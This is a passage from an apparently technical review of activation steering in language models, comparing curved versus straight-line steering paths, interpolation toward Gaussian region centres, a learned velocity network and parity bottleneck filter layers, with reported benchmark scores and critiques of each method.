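The model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday when steering followed the curve. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

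To score how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary output distributions. At each point of a path, they measured the Bhattacharyya distance between the steered distribution p and the nearest distribution q on that curve:

d(p, q) = −ln Σ √(p · q)

It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the natural output for Monday gives Monday a probability of 0.8 and Sunday and Tuesday 0.1 each. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is then at a distance of −ln √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.46. The researchers accumulated the distance over 50 points along each path, so lower scores are better:

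| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

This is a cleaner test than the previous two because both paths start and end at the same states, and both replace the whole hidden state, overwriting what the prompt contributed. The difference in their outputs must come from where the states in between lie. So for these tasks, states off the manifold produce unnatural outputs, and overwriting the prompt's contribution can't be the reason.

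Another possible reason is that the middle of the loop is close to the average of all seven days, so a state there contains hardly any information about which day is the answer. The model may process that state perfectly well and still spread its probability across the days.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting from natural outputs and searching for hidden states that would produce them. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. But the researchers searched only within 32 leading principal components of the natural states, which excludes most of the unnatural states that might have worked as well.

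This may tell us little about ordinary steering, because both methods end at the same state and a user who wants the answer "Thursday" doesn't care about the states in between. The straight line also never goes beyond the average for the target day, so it corresponds to values of α between 0 and 1 with an unscaled vector. Strong steering goes far past the target, where a curve fitted between natural states can't be used as a guide (and following the loop further would lead back to Monday).

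Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast on a two-dimensional grid of words that Llama learned from its prompt. In a small video model of a car on a hill, the straight path produced frames in which the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. But their language experiments all measured the next token, not longer text, and used concepts whose structure they knew in advance. Nobody knows which states lie between an honest answer and a flattering one, or in what order. They say that refusal and sycophancy remain untested, and that such concepts may need a different description.

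### Moving toward the centre of a region

A method that needs no such order moves a state toward a place where natural states are common. Shafran and colleagues had divided the natural states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into thousands of Gaussian regions. To steer toward a region with centre μ, they interpolate:

h ← (1 − α)h + αμ

with α between 0 and 1. They interpolate because μ is a location, not a direction. For the directions in which states vary within a region, they use ordinary addition. They report that steering toward centres beat sparse-autoencoder features in most settings and typically doubled the score for coherence and concept.

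Interpolation can't overshoot, since the state is at the centre of the region when α reaches 1. But it differs less from addition than it seems to, because we can rewrite the formula as

(1 − α) · (h + α/(1 − α) · μ)

The part in brackets adds the centre at strength α/(1 − α), and the factor in front changes only the length. Interpolation therefore gives the same direction as adding μ once when α = 0.5, and nine times when α = 0.9. RMSNorm removes the difference in length, so the next layer's attention receives the same input from interpolation as from the matching addition. If the state and the centre are equally long and at right angles, interpolating halfway shortens the state to 71% of its length, while adding μ once lengthens it to 141%.

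Comparing interpolation with addition is informative only if the two use matching strengths. Otherwise, one may do better because its strengths happened to be closer to the best one. At matching strengths, any difference in the text would have to come from the length of the hidden states. That would favour addition, because longer states did less damage at high concept scores in the experiments with matched rotation and scaled rotation.

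The centre of a region, like the centre of a single Gaussian, isn't a typical natural state. Steering toward it can still work, which suggests that the later layers can process states that aren't typical in every respect. The advantage over sparse-autoencoder features may also have other causes, such as the centres representing their concepts more accurately.

### Learning the displacement from good text

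Instead of modelling natural states, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network to move hidden states wherever the resulting text is good. The network receives the current state and a description of the concept in words, and computes a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which to move. The program takes N steps:

h ← h + (T/N) · velocity(h, time, concept)

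T acts as the steering strength. The researchers mainly used three steps and T = 2, at layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models. They trained on about 16,000 concepts, lowering the model's loss on answers that express each concept and adding a small penalty to keep the velocities for different concepts apart.

Adding a steering vector moves all tokens in the same direction, so the cosine between any two displacements is 1. With the trained network, the mean cosine was only 0.294 (about 73 degrees), so the best move seems to depend heavily on the token. Tokens close to each other in the text had more similar displacements.

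The text was good as well. The table gives combined AxBench scores, out of 2. All rows except the last are for concepts the methods were not trained on.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Written instruction | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |

The method beats a written instruction by a very small margin on the larger model, but no other learned steering method in the comparison beat one on unseen concepts.

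Jin and colleagues' method moves a hidden state in several steps, but only the final state goes to the next layer, so whether the states along the way are natural makes no difference to the text. They present their results as evidence about the shape of the space of hidden states because the paths are curved. With ten steps, the early ones pointed in quite different directions from the late ones (cosines below 0.25, compared with more than 0.7 among the late steps). But a network with a single step still scored 0.837 on the smaller model, most of the gain over a difference of means.

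Testing the manifold explanation requires knowing where the final states lie. The training objective doesn't include distance from natural states, and the researchers analyzed the directions and lengths of the moves but not this distance. If the final states are close to natural ones, training for good text was enough to bring them near the manifold, but if they are far away, good text doesn't require natural states. Anyone with the trained network could check this by computing a Mahalanobis distance, or GLP's loss if they trained a GLP on the same layer.

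The method doesn't prevent damage at every strength. The researchers trained the network with the strength, T, between 0.5 and 2. At T = 4, the smaller model's fluency fell to about 0.85 out of 2, and to about 0.2 without the penalty that separates the concepts. The network avoids damage over the range it was trained on. This could be because it learned which states are natural or because it learned which changes leave the prompt's information usable.

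### Filtering inside the model

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, trained GPT-2-style models with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters that filter the input to every feed-forward network. The filter compares the input with a fixed dictionary of feature directions, keeps only a combination of the few that match best, and restores the input's original length.

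The dictionary takes up almost no memory because the program computes each direction from the feature's number. Most directions have entries of ±1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a hidden state, and each entry's sign depends on whether the sum of certain binary digits of the feature's number is odd or even. Any two directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of at most about 0.045 in the larger model.

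If harmful steering consists of components the model never uses, such a filter should remove them before they reach the feed-forward networks. Mack and colleagues trained a model with the filter and an ordinary model to about the same loss. They report that steering was more effective in the filtered model than in the ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder.

But the filter only limits how many directions get through, so the resulting state can still be improbable. A steering vector along one of the features passes at any strength. It can also change which other features the filter selects. With a cosine of 0.045 between two features, a push of 100 along one changes the other's match by up to 4.5, which may be enough to replace a relevant feature with an irrelevant one. And since Mack and colleagues fixed the dictionary before training, a sparse combination of its directions may not occur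 in ordinary text.

The filtered models were also steered along features that their own layers use, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features are reconstructed by a separate network. The larger filtered model needed 20 billion tokens of training text to reach the same loss that the ordinary model reached with 3 billion. Janiak and colleagues found that more training sharpens the boundaries between stable regions, so the difference in training alone could change how a model responds to steering.

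The filtered models would allow a more direct test, in which researchers split a steering vector into the part the filter keeps and the part it drops, add each separately at the same length, and compare the damage to the text. Attention still receives the unfiltered residual stream, so a displacement that the filter drops can reach the later layers only through attention.
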